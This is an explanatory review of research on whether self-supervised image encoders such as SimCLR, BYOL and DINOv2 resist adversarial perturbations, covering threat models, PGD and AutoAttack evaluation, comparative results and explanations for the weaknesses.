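# Do unsupervised and self-supervised objectives give adversarially robust representations?

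## What is an adversarially robust representation?

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on unlabelled data. It usually produces an *encoder*, a network f that turns an input x, such as a photograph, into a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. That vector, f(x), is the *representation* of x. Other people then use it to train classifiers, search photo collections, or outline the objects in a street scene. An encoder is adversarially robust if even the most damaging small change to the input leaves the representation close to where it was. This is a much stricter requirement than robustness to a typical small change.

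Ordinary encoders can be far from robust, as an image search shows. In *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime*, Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021) used an encoder trained with BYOL ("Bootstrap Your Own Latent", a self-supervised method) to search CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The search returns the images whose representations are closest in direction to the query's. For a photograph of an aeroplane, the nearest matches resembled the query in appearance or subject. When the researchers added a small, deliberately chosen perturbation to the photograph, it looked the same to a person, but the search returned animals. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur. But the search used no classifier or labels, so the fault must lie in the representation.

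### Training without labels

A *self-supervised objective* is a training loss whose targets come from the data themselves. Some train the network to fill in hidden patches of an image. Much of the work on robustness builds on *instance discrimination*, in which the network learns to recognise two altered copies of one image as the same image and all other images as different. In *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) found on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that a network could learn a useful representation by telling individual images apart, without class labels.

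Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, gave the idea a particularly plain form, SimCLR. Take a batch of N images and alter each one twice at random, by cropping and resizing it, distorting its colours and blurring it. This gives 2N altered copies, or views. Two views of the same image form a positive pair; views of different images form negative pairs. Each view passes through the encoder and then through a *projector*, a small extra network g, which gives a vector z = g(f(x)). For a positive pair of views i and j, the *contrastive loss* is

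$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The temperature τ is a positive number that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The sum in the denominator runs over every view in the batch except i, so it includes the positive partner j. The fraction can be read as the model's probability that j is the other copy of i, and the loss is small when that probability is near 1.

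The smallest possible batch has two images and therefore four views, so each view has one positive and two negatives. Suppose the positive similarity is 0.9, the negative similarities are 0.2 and −0.1, and τ is 0.5. The three exponentials are exp(1.8) = 6.05, exp(0.4) = 1.49 and exp(−0.2) = 0.82. The fraction is 6.05/8.36, or 0.72, and the loss is 0.32. If the positive similarity dropped to 0.1 and nothing else changed, the loss would rise to 1.06. An attacker can raise the loss this way without knowing any labels. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) introduced instance-wise attacks based on this idea.

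Real batches are far larger. Chen and colleagues' largest has 8,192 images, which gives each positive pair 16,382 negatives. Many of those will be *false negatives*, pairs that training pushes apart even though both images show the same kind of thing, because there are no labels to mark two photographs as aeroplanes. The alterations are drawn at random, so the loss rewards agreement between the views sampled in training and has no term for the worst view that could have been drawn.

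BYOL, the method behind the aeroplane example, uses no negatives. It trains one network to predict the output of a second, slowly updated copy of itself on another view of the same image. Any method that rewards only agreement risks *collapse*, in which the encoder achieves perfect agreement by giving every input nearly the same representation, which makes it useless. Gowal and colleagues point out that a collapsed representation is also perfectly robust to attack, since no perturbation can move it. Stability is therefore useful only if the encoder still gives different images distinguishable representations.

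After training, the engineer discards the projector and keeps the encoder f, which is commonly used in one of two ways. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on the representations while the encoder stays frozen. With a probe on SimCLR representations, Chen and colleagues reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, matching a standard network trained with labels from the start. *Fine-tuning* also adjusts the encoder's weights, using labelled examples. This difference matters for robustness because a probe inherits the frozen encoder's weaknesses, while fine-tuning can change them.

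### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a *threat model*, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For images, the attacker's goal is usually to cause any wrong answer. The attacker can usually add an *adversarial perturbation* δ, a change to the input chosen to do the most harm within a size limit ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε, commonly 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. A common ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 128/255, which is about 2.3 brightness steps per value when spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values.

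Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. This assumption is accurate for an encoder that anyone can download. They also acknowledge that norm limits match real threats poorly, since real attackers need not keep their changes small. They defend the limits on the grounds that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

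Adversarial robustness differs from ordinary reliability because an attacker can choose the input. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) tested systems built on DINOv2, a large self-supervised encoder, and found that they coped well with everyday degradations such as blur and JPEG compression but did not withstand deliberate attack. They use "robustness" only for resistance to everyday degradation and call resistance to an attacker "security", which most of the literature calls "adversarial robustness". Random testing also cannot show that a system will withstand an attacker. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a system that fails once in a billion tries will get through a million random trials without a failure more than 99.9% of the time.

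So the attacker has to search. The standard method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field. In its ℓ∞ form it repeats one line:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

L is the loss of a model with weights θ on an input whose correct label is y. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and the step moves every value by α in the direction that increases it. S is the set of permitted perturbations, and Π is the projection that brings the result back inside the limit. With ε = 8/255, a pixel that starts at brightness 100 must stay between 92 and 108, so if a step takes it to 110, the projection returns it to 108. A typical attack starts from a random point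 inside the limit and takes 20 steps of two brightness units each.

*Adversarial training* puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates for each training image. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images, with the loss averaged over the data. Both parts use the label y, so a method for unlabelled data needs a substitute for it.

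Evaluations usually report two figures. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unchanged test images that a classifier gets right. *Robust accuracy* is the share it still gets right when an attacker perturbs each image within the threat model. PGD can fail on an image either because no harmful perturbation exists or because the search missed one. Both cases count as robust, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can overstate it.

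Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of the problem to PGD itself, including its fixed step size and its usual loss. When a classifier puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. One CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 81.30% and still had an accuracy of 79.67% under their improved PGD with the usual loss. A broader set of attacks reduced the same model's accuracy to 40.22%.

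That broader set, *AutoAttack*, combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size (one of them with a loss unaffected by inflated class scores), an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was more than 10 percentage points lower. The robust accuracy of one defence on handwritten digits fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, which is a good part of why adversarial training remained the method that new defences had to beat.

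Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test, and Carlini and colleagues would add attacks designed against the particular defence. AutoAttack works on class scores, so an encoder needs a classifier on top before it can be tested this way.

### A stable representation and a stable label

That last limitation points to a distinction between two properties. An encoder f has *invariance* if f(x + δ) stays close to f(x) for every permitted δ, regardless of the task. The second property also depends on a downstream classifier h, and it holds if the label h(f(x + δ)) is the same as h(f(x)) for every permitted δ. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) writes the two failures as separate conditions, first that the encoder's output changes and then that the prediction changes. The first condition is a bare inequality,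 which nearly any perturbation would satisfy, so experiments need a measure of distance. Pulfer and colleagues use PGD to minimise the cosine similarity between the two representations. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, use it to maximise the Euclidean distance.

If a perturbation does not change the representation, it cannot change the prediction of any classifier built on that representation. Real encoders are only approximately invariant, so whether a classifier's prediction changes depends on its *margin*, which is how far the representation can move before the prediction changes. The representation can also move far without changing the prediction if it moves in directions the classifier ignores.

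Kowalczuk and colleagues found that a classifier can be much more accurate under an attack on its representation than under an attack on its own loss. They took an encoder trained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, fine-tuned it without labels to resist perturbations, and added a linear probe for CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 91%. Accuracy was still 73% under perturbations chosen to move the representation as far as possible, but fell to 2% under PGD aimed at the classifier's loss, with the same ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. This is probably because the perturbation that moves the representation furthest is often not the one that moves it across the classifier's boundary, so an attacker who knows the boundary can do more damage while moving the representation less. Accuracy under an attack on the representation therefore cannot replace robust accuracy, although papers sometimes report the two side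 by side under similar names.

This leaves three questions. Do ordinary self-supervised objectives produce invariant encoders? If not, can training without labels produce one if it includes the perturbation? And does an invariant encoder give classifiers whose labels stay the same under attack? The third question is the one that matters to users of a classifier, and training an invariant encoder without labels is much less useful if the classifiers built on it can still be attacked successfully.

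Robust representations matter in practice because many teams share encoders. Training a large encoder is expensive, so teams often download the same public model, which an attacker can also download, and add a small component for classification, segmentation or depth estimation. Pulfer and colleagues perturbed images using only the encoder, with no knowledge of the added component, and a single perturbed image misled both a classifier and a segmentation system. An attack designed for one of the two tasks did more damage to that task but transferred poorly to the other. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes a similar attack on a model's internal attention mechanism as well as its representations, which also disrupted a variety of tasks.

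Repairing an encoder after pre-training looks unattractive. According to Lei and colleagues, attacks of this kind can survive fine-tuning on the user's own data. They also cite an earlier defence, Gen-AF, which fine-tunes the encoder against perturbations for one task. It raised robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% but cut clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%, and it has to be repeated for every new task.

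If the encoder is frozen, the classifier on top can do little to make up for the encoder's vulnerability. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) uses a measure of that vulnerability to prove a lower bound on the error of any such classifier under attack. Gowal and colleagues trained a linear classifier adversarially, with labels, on a frozen BYOL encoder. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 91.23%, but its robust accuracy at the ℓ2 limit of 128/255 was only 0.05%. When the encoder had been adversarially trained, the same procedure gave 77.61% robust accuracy, and a linear classifier trained without attacks gave 77.09%.

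## How robust are ordinary self-supervised encoders?

A frozen BYOL encoder that leaves a classifier with 0.05% robust accuracy is clearly not robust, but ordinary supervised networks also fail under attack, so we can't tell from that figure whether training without labels made things worse. Two papers compare the two kinds of training directly and reach conflicting conclusions. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) reports that contrastive encoders are more fragile than supervised ones. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) concludes that self-supervised encoders are generally more robust. Most of the conflict comes from what each group averaged over. Both groups attacked some of the same public networks, and their results for the simplest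 attack nearly match.

### Matched networks on small images

Public networks differ in more than their training objective, so Gupta and colleagues began by training their own on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Every network was a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers. They trained each one for 1,000 passes through the images, used nearly the same random image alterations for all of them, and averaged the results over five runs.

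The three networks differed only in their loss. The first learned from labels with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The second used SimCLR's contrastive loss, without labels. The third used *supervised contrastive learning*, which pulls together all images of a class and pushes apart only images of different classes. The third network makes the experiment much more informative because it closely resembles SimCLR except in how it chooses pairs.

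On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 95.4% for cross-entropy, 95.5% for supervised contrastive learning and 92.7% for SimCLR. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, a single brightness step, accuracy fell to 18.6%, 24.3% and 13.7%. SimCLR came last under every attack tested on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The advantage of supervised contrastive learning over cross-entropy was less stable and mostly disappeared on CIFAR-100, with 11.9% against 13.6% under AutoAttack.

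Contrastive training on video gave a similar result. The researchers compared a supervised action-recognition network with two contrastive ones on UCF101, a collection of short clips of human actions. TCLR, one of the contrastive networks, had a clean accuracy of 75.5%, far above the supervised network's 59.4%. But under AutoAttack at 1/255, TCLR's accuracy fell to 4.0%, while the supervised network's fell to 12.6%.

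The absolute numbers are uncertain because two tables in the paper give different results for what appear to be the same two CIFAR-10 networks at the same ℓ2 limit of 0.25. One table gives 18.4% for supervised contrastive learning and 8.3% for SimCLR, while the other gives 24.8% and 17.1%. The argument depends on the order of the two methods, which is the same in both tables.

Some of the attacks are also much weaker than others. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) takes a single gradient step of the full permitted size. SimCLR's accuracy was 26.8% under FGSM at 8/255, about twice its accuracy under AutoAttack at only 1/255. FGSM scores are useful for comparing networks, but they are a poor estimate of worst-case accuracy.

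### The same networks, averaged differently

Çağatan and colleagues studied eight ResNet-50 encoders on ImageNet, all trained earlier by other groups. Seven were self-supervised, and the eighth was the standard supervised ResNet-50 from the PyTorch library. Of the self-supervised methods, SimCLR and MoCo v3 ("Momentum Contrast") are contrastive. BYOL and DINO each train one network to match another and need no negatives. SwAV groups images into clusters and trains the network to put two views of an image in the same cluster. Barlow Twins and VICReg avoid collapse by penalizing representations whose coordinates duplicate one another.

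The group ran 34 attacks on each network. Eighteen compute a separate perturbation for each image, as in the threat models described so far. The other 16 compute a *universal perturbation*, a single pattern added to every image. Each network's score is the share of its clean accuracy that it loses, averaged over attacks. The table gives this score and the accuracy under two individual attacks.

| Network (ResNet-50) | Clean accuracy | FGSM, 0.25/255 | PGD, 1/255 | Loss, per-image attacks | Loss, universal attacks | Loss, all attacks |
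|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 42.7% | 0.8% | 54% | 36% | 46% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 39.4% | 0.5% | 56% | 39% | 48% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 42.4% | 1.2% | 54% | 42% | 48% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 42.4% | 1.2% | 54% | 43% | 49% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 24.3% | 0.2% | 61% | 44% | 53% |
| Supervised | 76.1% | 38.8% | 0.3% | 59% | 50% | 55% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0.1% | 64% | 44% | 55% |
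| SwAV | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0.1% | 63% | 50% | 57% |

The results do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that self-supervised models "consistently" show better robustness. The abstract says "generally". SwAV loses more than the supervised network, and DINO loses the same amount. Without the universal attacks, SimCLR also falls behind the supervised network, which then ranks below four self-supervised encoders and above three.

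Even the count of four may be too high, because the results for Barlow Twins and VICReg are within a tenth of a percentage point of each other on 16 of the 18 per-image attacks. This is surprising for two networks trained separately with different losses, and it would be safer to treat them as one piece of evidence.

Gupta and colleagues had also tested public ImageNet networks, so their results can be compared directly with those of Çağatan and colleagues. For FGSM at 0.25/255, the two studies respectively report 38.20% and 38.83% for the supervised ResNet-50, 24.33% and 24.29% for SimCLR, 23.35% and 24.71% for SwAV, and 39.40% and 39.41% for BYOL. For two vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), the FGSM results match to the second decimal place.

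Results for these networks under a simple attack are largely consistent: SimCLR and SwAV are weaker than the supervised ResNet-50, and BYOL is about level with it or slightly ahead. Gupta and colleagues mainly tested contrastive encoders and those they considered similar, and found them weak. Çağatan and colleagues added MoCo v3, Barlow Twins, VICReg and DINO. As ResNets, all of these except DINO do well. They also added universal perturbations, which hurt the supervised network more than most of the others.

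The results for iterative attacks agree less well. A 40-step search should do at least as much damage as a single step within the same limit. But in Çağatan and colleagues' results at 0.25/255, SimCLR keeps 24.29% accuracy after one step of FGSM and 26.79% after 40 steps of PGD, which suggests that their PGD was poorly tuned for such a small limit. Gupta and colleagues' 40-step PGD at the same limit left SimCLR with 10.89% and the supervised network with 28.22%. Their attack found more of the harmful perturbations and showed a wider gap between the two networks.

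An average over 34 attacks is an imperfect way to rank the networks. One attack changes a single pixel and lowers the supervised network's accuracy by less than three percentage points. Two others reduce every network's accuracy to zero or almost zero. Attacks this weak or this strong do little to show which network is better, so the ranking depends on the attacks in between and on how many of each kind the researchers chose to run.

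The choice of dataset also matters. Çağatan and colleagues trained linear probes for CIFAR-10 on their ImageNet encoders and attacked them with FGSM at the smallest perturbation limit. The supervised encoder lost 53% of its accuracy, while the self-supervised ones lost between 58% and 79%. The supervised encoder also lost the least on CIFAR-100, but across all the transfer datasets and attacks it was again among the least robust.

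The matched CIFAR networks are better evidence than the public ones on whether the contrastive objective itself causes fragility. Developers usually train self-supervised networks for longer than supervised ones and with different data augmentations, and the 2025 comparison includes only one supervised network. That comparison does cover more objectives, however, and its self-supervised encoders vary more among themselves than their average differs from the supervised network, which makes any general statement about "self-supervised learning" hard to defend.

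### How small the differences are

These results all concern very small perturbations. A limit of 0.25/255 is a quarter of one brightness step, and an ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so saving the attacked image would erase the perturbation. Results at that size measure how sensitive a network is, not whether someone could attack it by uploading a picture.

When PGD can change each pixel value by 1/255, one full step in an image file, the ResNets in both studies misclassify about 98% of images or more, and the differences between them nearly vanish. Gupta and colleagues measured accuracies of 0.65% for the supervised ResNet-50, 0.24% for SimCLR, 0.20% for SwAV and 1.89% for BYOL. Çağatan and colleagues measured between 0.14% and 1.20% across all eight of their networks.

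The CIFAR-10 networks do better at that perturbation size, but they fail well below the conventional limit of 8/255. Under AutoAttack at 2/255, supervised contrastive learning keeps 11.5% accuracy and SimCLR keeps 4.3%. PGD at 8/255 reduces both to 0.0%.

Vision transformers are somewhat more robust. Gupta and colleagues tested three ViT-B models, and the supervised one did best under PGD at 1/255, keeping 27.53% accuracy, compared with 14.14% for DINO and 2.42% for MoCo v3. But under AutoAttack at 0.25/255, DINO did better than the supervised model, with 51.46% against 46.99%.

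Claims that one ordinary encoder is more robust than another usually concern how quickly accuracy collapses as the perturbation grows from zero to 1/255 or 2/255. These claims are much weaker than those made for adversarially trained encoders, which developers test at 8/255.

### Do false negatives explain the weakness?

Gupta and colleagues offer a three-step explanation for the gap on matched CIFAR networks. The first step is that contrastive training pushes apart false negatives, which are pairs of images from the same class treated as negatives. With ten equally common classes, about one negative pair in ten is false.

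According to the first step, this repulsion spreads individual images evenly over the space of representations. The researchers rely on a result by Wang and Isola (2020) for vectors z of length 1, which lie on the surface of a sphere. As the number of negatives grows, the contrastive loss approaches, apart from a constant, the sum

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[z^\top z^{+}\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{z^-}\, e^{\,z^\top z^{-}/\tau}\Big]$$

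Here z⁺ comes from another view of the same image and z⁻ from a randomly chosen image. The left term rewards *alignment*, where the representations of two views of an image point the same way. The right term rewards *uniformity*. It is smallest when the representations cover the sphere evenly, and it treats two aeroplanes exactly as it treats an aeroplane and a horse. Supervised contrastive learning spreads out the classes instead, because it does not reward separating two images with the same label.

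Spreading images evenly separates the classes less well than clustering each class tightly. For example, if ten classes each occupy a 36-degree arc of a circle and every image sits at the middle of its arc, each image is 18 degrees from the nearest boundary. If the images fill the arcs evenly, the average distance is only 9 degrees, and one image in 18 is within one degree of another class.

Gupta and colleagues measured separation as the average distance between images of different classes divided by the average distance between images of the same class. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.98 for the supervised contrastive network and 1.19 for SimCLR, which means that SimCLR placed images of different classes only 19% further apart on average than images of the same class.

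They also give a geometric derivation, but it supports only the direction of the effect. It divides the sphere's surface equally among C classes, then equally among N images, and takes the ratio of the two shares. That ratio is N/C, which would be 5,000 for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 10 classes. The measured value of 1.19 is instead a ratio of average distances.

The last step of the argument is that crowded classes are easier to attack, because more images lie near a boundary, where a small push takes them across. This is plausible but incomplete. An encoder could pack each class tightly and still be so sensitive to certain perturbations that the larger margin didn't help, and the class-separation ratio doesn't measure this sensitivity. The argument also has a second gap, because SimCLR's loss spreads out the projector's output, while the classifier uses the encoder's representation,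 which is the projector's input.

The best evidence for the explanation is an intervention by Gupta and colleagues, who changed SimCLR so that it no longer pushed apart pairs that the network already represented very similarly. They reasoned that these pairs were probably false negatives. Because the network measures similarity poorly early in training, they started the threshold at a cosine similarity of 0.99 and lowered it to 0.7 as training went on. The method uses no labels and no adversarial training.

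The modified SimCLR was more robust than the original on every reported attack. Its AutoAttack accuracy at 1/255 rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, slightly above the ordinary cross-entropy network's 18.6% but below the 24.3% for supervised contrastive learning. Its accuracy under FGSM at 16/255 rose from 13.4% to 24.9%, compared with 31.8% for supervised contrastive learning. The paper's headline claim that the method closes up to 68% of the gap comes from this FGSM result and measures the gap in the share of clean accuracy lost.

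So false negatives, or something closely tied to them, contribute to SimCLR's weakness, but how much is less certain. Two earlier methods for removing false negatives raised clean accuracy more, to about 95%, but raised AutoAttack accuracy only to 14.7% and 15.1%. Removing false negatives makes a contrastive encoder roughly as robust as a supervised network, but an encoder with 19.3% accuracy at one brightness step and 8.7% at two is still fragile.

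The false-negative explanation is harder to apply to ImageNet. With 1,000 classes, only about one negative pair in a thousand is false, yet SimCLR trails the supervised ResNet by a wide margin there too. A few false negatives could still have a large influence, because same-class images are often the most similar negatives and the contrastive loss pushes hardest against those. The ImageNet comparison is not controlled well enough to tell whether this happens.

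Encoders trained without negatives give mixed evidence. Gupta and colleagues note that BYOL is as robust as the supervised ResNet and that the DINO transformer is more robust than the contrastive MoCo v3 transformer. SwAV has no explicit negatives either, but its training also spreads images out by dividing them equally among clusters, so its low robustness fits the uniformity account. Çağatan and colleagues later found the opposite ranking for MoCo v3 and DINO when both used a ResNet. MoCo v3 was the most robust network they tested, and DINO was the least robust under per-image attacks. Whether a method uses negatives therefore can't be the main thing that determines robustness across methods.

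Çağatan and colleagues also measured the distances within and between classes, using CIFAR-10 images and encoders pre-trained on ImageNet, and found no meaningful correlation with robustness. This counts against class separation as a general predictor of robustness. In the earlier experiment, however, the researchers trained on CIFAR-10 itself and changed only the loss. Class separation might therefore explain the difference between two otherwise identical networks, even if it can't be used to rank eight networks that differ in many ways.

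They had more success with the ratio, under FGSM, of the change in direction of the class scores to the change in direction of the representation, which measures how the classifier passes on a disturbance. For linear probes, encoders with a higher ratio tended to lose more accuracy. On CIFAR-10, SwAV had a ratio of 3.1 and lost 79%, while SimCLR had a ratio of 1.5 and lost 58%. A regression on this ratio and a similar one for the size of the changes explained between 56% and 85% of the variation, depending on the dataset, but a fit that good is not very hard to get with only eight networks and two predictors. After fine-tuning, the relationship mostly disappeared.

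### Architecture, projector and training length

If negatives don't determine how robust an encoder is, something else in the training recipe must. Çağatan and colleagues examined several possible factors, again using public networks, so most of their comparisons change more than one factor at a time.

The effect of architecture depends on the objective. DINO improves a great deal when it trains a vision transformer. Its average loss under per-image attacks falls from 64% with a ResNet-50 to 51% with a transformer of similar size and 45% with the larger ViT-B. MoCo v3 does not improve, with losses of 54%, 58% and 54%. The study reports a much larger deterioration for MoCo v3, from 46% to 61% with the similar-sized transformer, but that figure includes universal attacks, many of which other researchers had designed for convolutional networks. Such averages are a poor basis for comparing architectures,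 because three variants of one such attack lowered each transformer's accuracy by less than one percentage point, while another attack reduced all four transformers to 0.10%, the level of random guessing.

MoCo, a contrastive method, became more robust with each version. Version 1 loses 71% of its accuracy over all attacks, version 2 loses 52% and version 3 loses 46%. Version 2 added a projector with several layers and stronger alterations to the training images, and the paper attributes most of the improvement to the projector. Nearly all of the improvement from version 1 to version 2 was against universal perturbations, where the loss fell from 77% to 39%. Under per-image attacks, it fell only from 66% to 64%.

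Version 3 brought the larger gain against per-image attacks, cutting the loss to 54%. It added a *prediction head*, a small extra network like the one in BYOL, and used larger batches. Longer training can't explain the gain. A MoCo v3 network trained for only 100 passes through the data has almost the same clean accuracy as the version 2 network (68.9% against 67.7%), but its accuracy under FGSM at 0.25/255 is 38.9%, compared with 22.0% for version 2. Çağatan and colleagues also credit the slowly updated second encoder that gives MoCo its name, but that seems unlikely, since version 1 already had one and was the least robust of the three.

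Longer training improves robustness slightly. MoCo v3's loss under per-image attacks falls from 56% to 54% between 100 and 1,000 passes, and SwAV's falls from 66% to 63% between 100 and 800. Neither change alters the ranking, and MoCo v3 after 100 passes is still well ahead of SwAV after 800. So longer training raises clean accuracy without reducing robustness.

The image alterations used in training may matter more than the paper suggests. It compares standard BYOL with a version trained without colour distortion and describes the effect on per-image attacks as modest. Under FGSM at 0.25/255, however, accuracy was 39.4% for the standard network and 23.5% for the version without colour distortion. Part of that gap reflects the second network's lower clean accuracy (63.8% against 74.6%), but it also lost a larger share of its accuracy, 63% against 47%. Networks trained with small batches showed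 a much smaller effect. Perhaps learning to ignore large random changes in colour also makes an encoder a little less sensitive to tiny deliberate ones.

### Larger encoders

The networks in both studies were trained on the 1.28 million images in ImageNet's training set. Many of the encoders people now download are much larger. The best known, DINOv2, has over a billion parameters in its biggest version and was trained on about 142 million carefully selected images. Whether scale has made such encoders robust depends heavily on how robustness is defined.

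*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models and found the largest DINOv2 the most robust. Attacks changed its answer on 10.3% of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with an average of 28.4% for self-supervised models and 34.3% for supervised ones. A tenfold increase in model size went with a reduction of about 13 percentage points in that rate. But the attacks were visible changes, such as geometric masks over the picture, blur or a different artistic style, and the researchers chose them without using the model's gradients. The results therefore don't show how DINOv2 responds to the worst perturbation within a small limit.

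The evidence on ordinary self-supervised encoders is much less favourable. Pulfer and colleagues attacked 18 encoders from seven self-supervised families and report that the attack works across datasets and model sizes. They first subtract the average representation of a set of training images. Some encoders place all their representations well away from the origin, so those of any two images point in nearly the same direction, and without this correction cosine similarity would be a poor measure of whether the attack had worked. They then take 50 PGD steps within 8/255 and save the result as an ordinary image file, so the perturbation has to survive rounding.

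Larger encoders are not necessarily more robust under these conditions. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes a system that finds manufacturing defects by comparing DINOv2 representations with those of a few normal examples. Under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, the smallest of three DINOv2 encoders, with 22 million parameters, held up better than those with 86 million and 304 million. The paper suggests that deeper networks amplify small changes in the input. The system included a defence, and small encoders were already the best choice for this task on clean images, so the result may not apply elsewhere. It does show that the size trend for visible changes can reverse under small, deliberate ones.

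DINOv2 may still be harder to attack than some alternatives. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) attacked image-forgery detectors with 14 steps of PGD at 8/255. For every detector they tested that was built on CLIP or Swin, the attack succeeded on all the images the detector had classified correctly. For the detector built on DINOv2, it succeeded on only 62%. Because the attack was so short, 62% is at most a lower bound on that detector's vulnerability.

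These weaknesses are difficult to remove once an encoder is part of a larger system. *Dithering Defense* (2026) gives the example of PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images using a frozen encoder called SigLIP. Adversarially training that encoder would mean retraining the whole model, so the paper proposes cleaning up the input instead.

An attacker who knows only the encoder can also push a downstream classifier towards the label of a chosen image. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) choose a target image and train a generator to make small perturbations that give other pictures nearly the same representation as the target. A classifier built on the encoder then tends to give these pictures the target's label, whatever set of labels it uses. They tested the attack on ten small encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10. In most combinations of training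 data and task, more than 95% of the attacked pictures received the target's label, though the rate dropped sharply in some cases where the attacker's images differed from those of the task. MoCo v3 was among the hardest to attack, which is consistent with its good results as a ResNet on ImageNet. One of the ten encoders was trained with supervised contrastive learning, the objective that did best in the matched CIFAR-10 comparison, but the attack still succeeded on at least 98% of its pictures in every setting.

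## Why can a representation be good on average and still change under a tiny perturbation?

The encoders in these comparisons learned to give two copies of a photograph similar representations even when a crop had cut away most of the image or a colour distortion had turned a red car purple. A far smaller change, of one brightness step per pixel, is still enough to make most of the classifiers built on these encoders fail. This is possible because training only keeps the difference between representations small on average, so an attacker can still search for a perturbation that makes it large.

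Let D be a distance between representations, and let t and t′ be two random alterations of an image x. Apart from whatever prevents collapse, a method such as SimCLR or BYOL minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t,t'}\big[D\big(f(t(x)),\,f(t'(x))\big)\big]$$

Robustness requires a different quantity to be small:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D\big(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

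A low average distance between the representations of two views puts no useful limit on the maximum. Suppose every representation has length 1, so the squared distance between two of them lies between 0 and 4. If training brings the average squared distance down to 0.01, one pair of views in 400 could still point in opposite directions. If only one pair in a billion were that bad, the average would barely change and training would do almost nothing to correct it, but an attacker needs only one such pair. The random alterations used in training also never produce most small perturbations, so those perturbations contribute nothing to the average.

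### The gap for a linear feature

The gap is easy to calculate for a simple feature, a weighted sum w·x of an image's pixel values. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has d = 3,072 values, and a perturbation δ changes the feature by w·δ.

Random sign noise adds ε or −ε to each value with equal probability. Most of the contributions cancel, so the feature typically shifts by ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. An attacker who knows the weights adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts it where the weight is negative. Nothing cancels, so the feature shifts by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 10,000 weights of size 1, random noise typically shifts the feature by 100ε, while the attacker shifts it by 10,000ε.

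If the weights look like draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the ratio is

$$\frac{\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\varepsilon\|w\|_2}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi}}\approx 44 \quad\text{for } d=3{,}072$$

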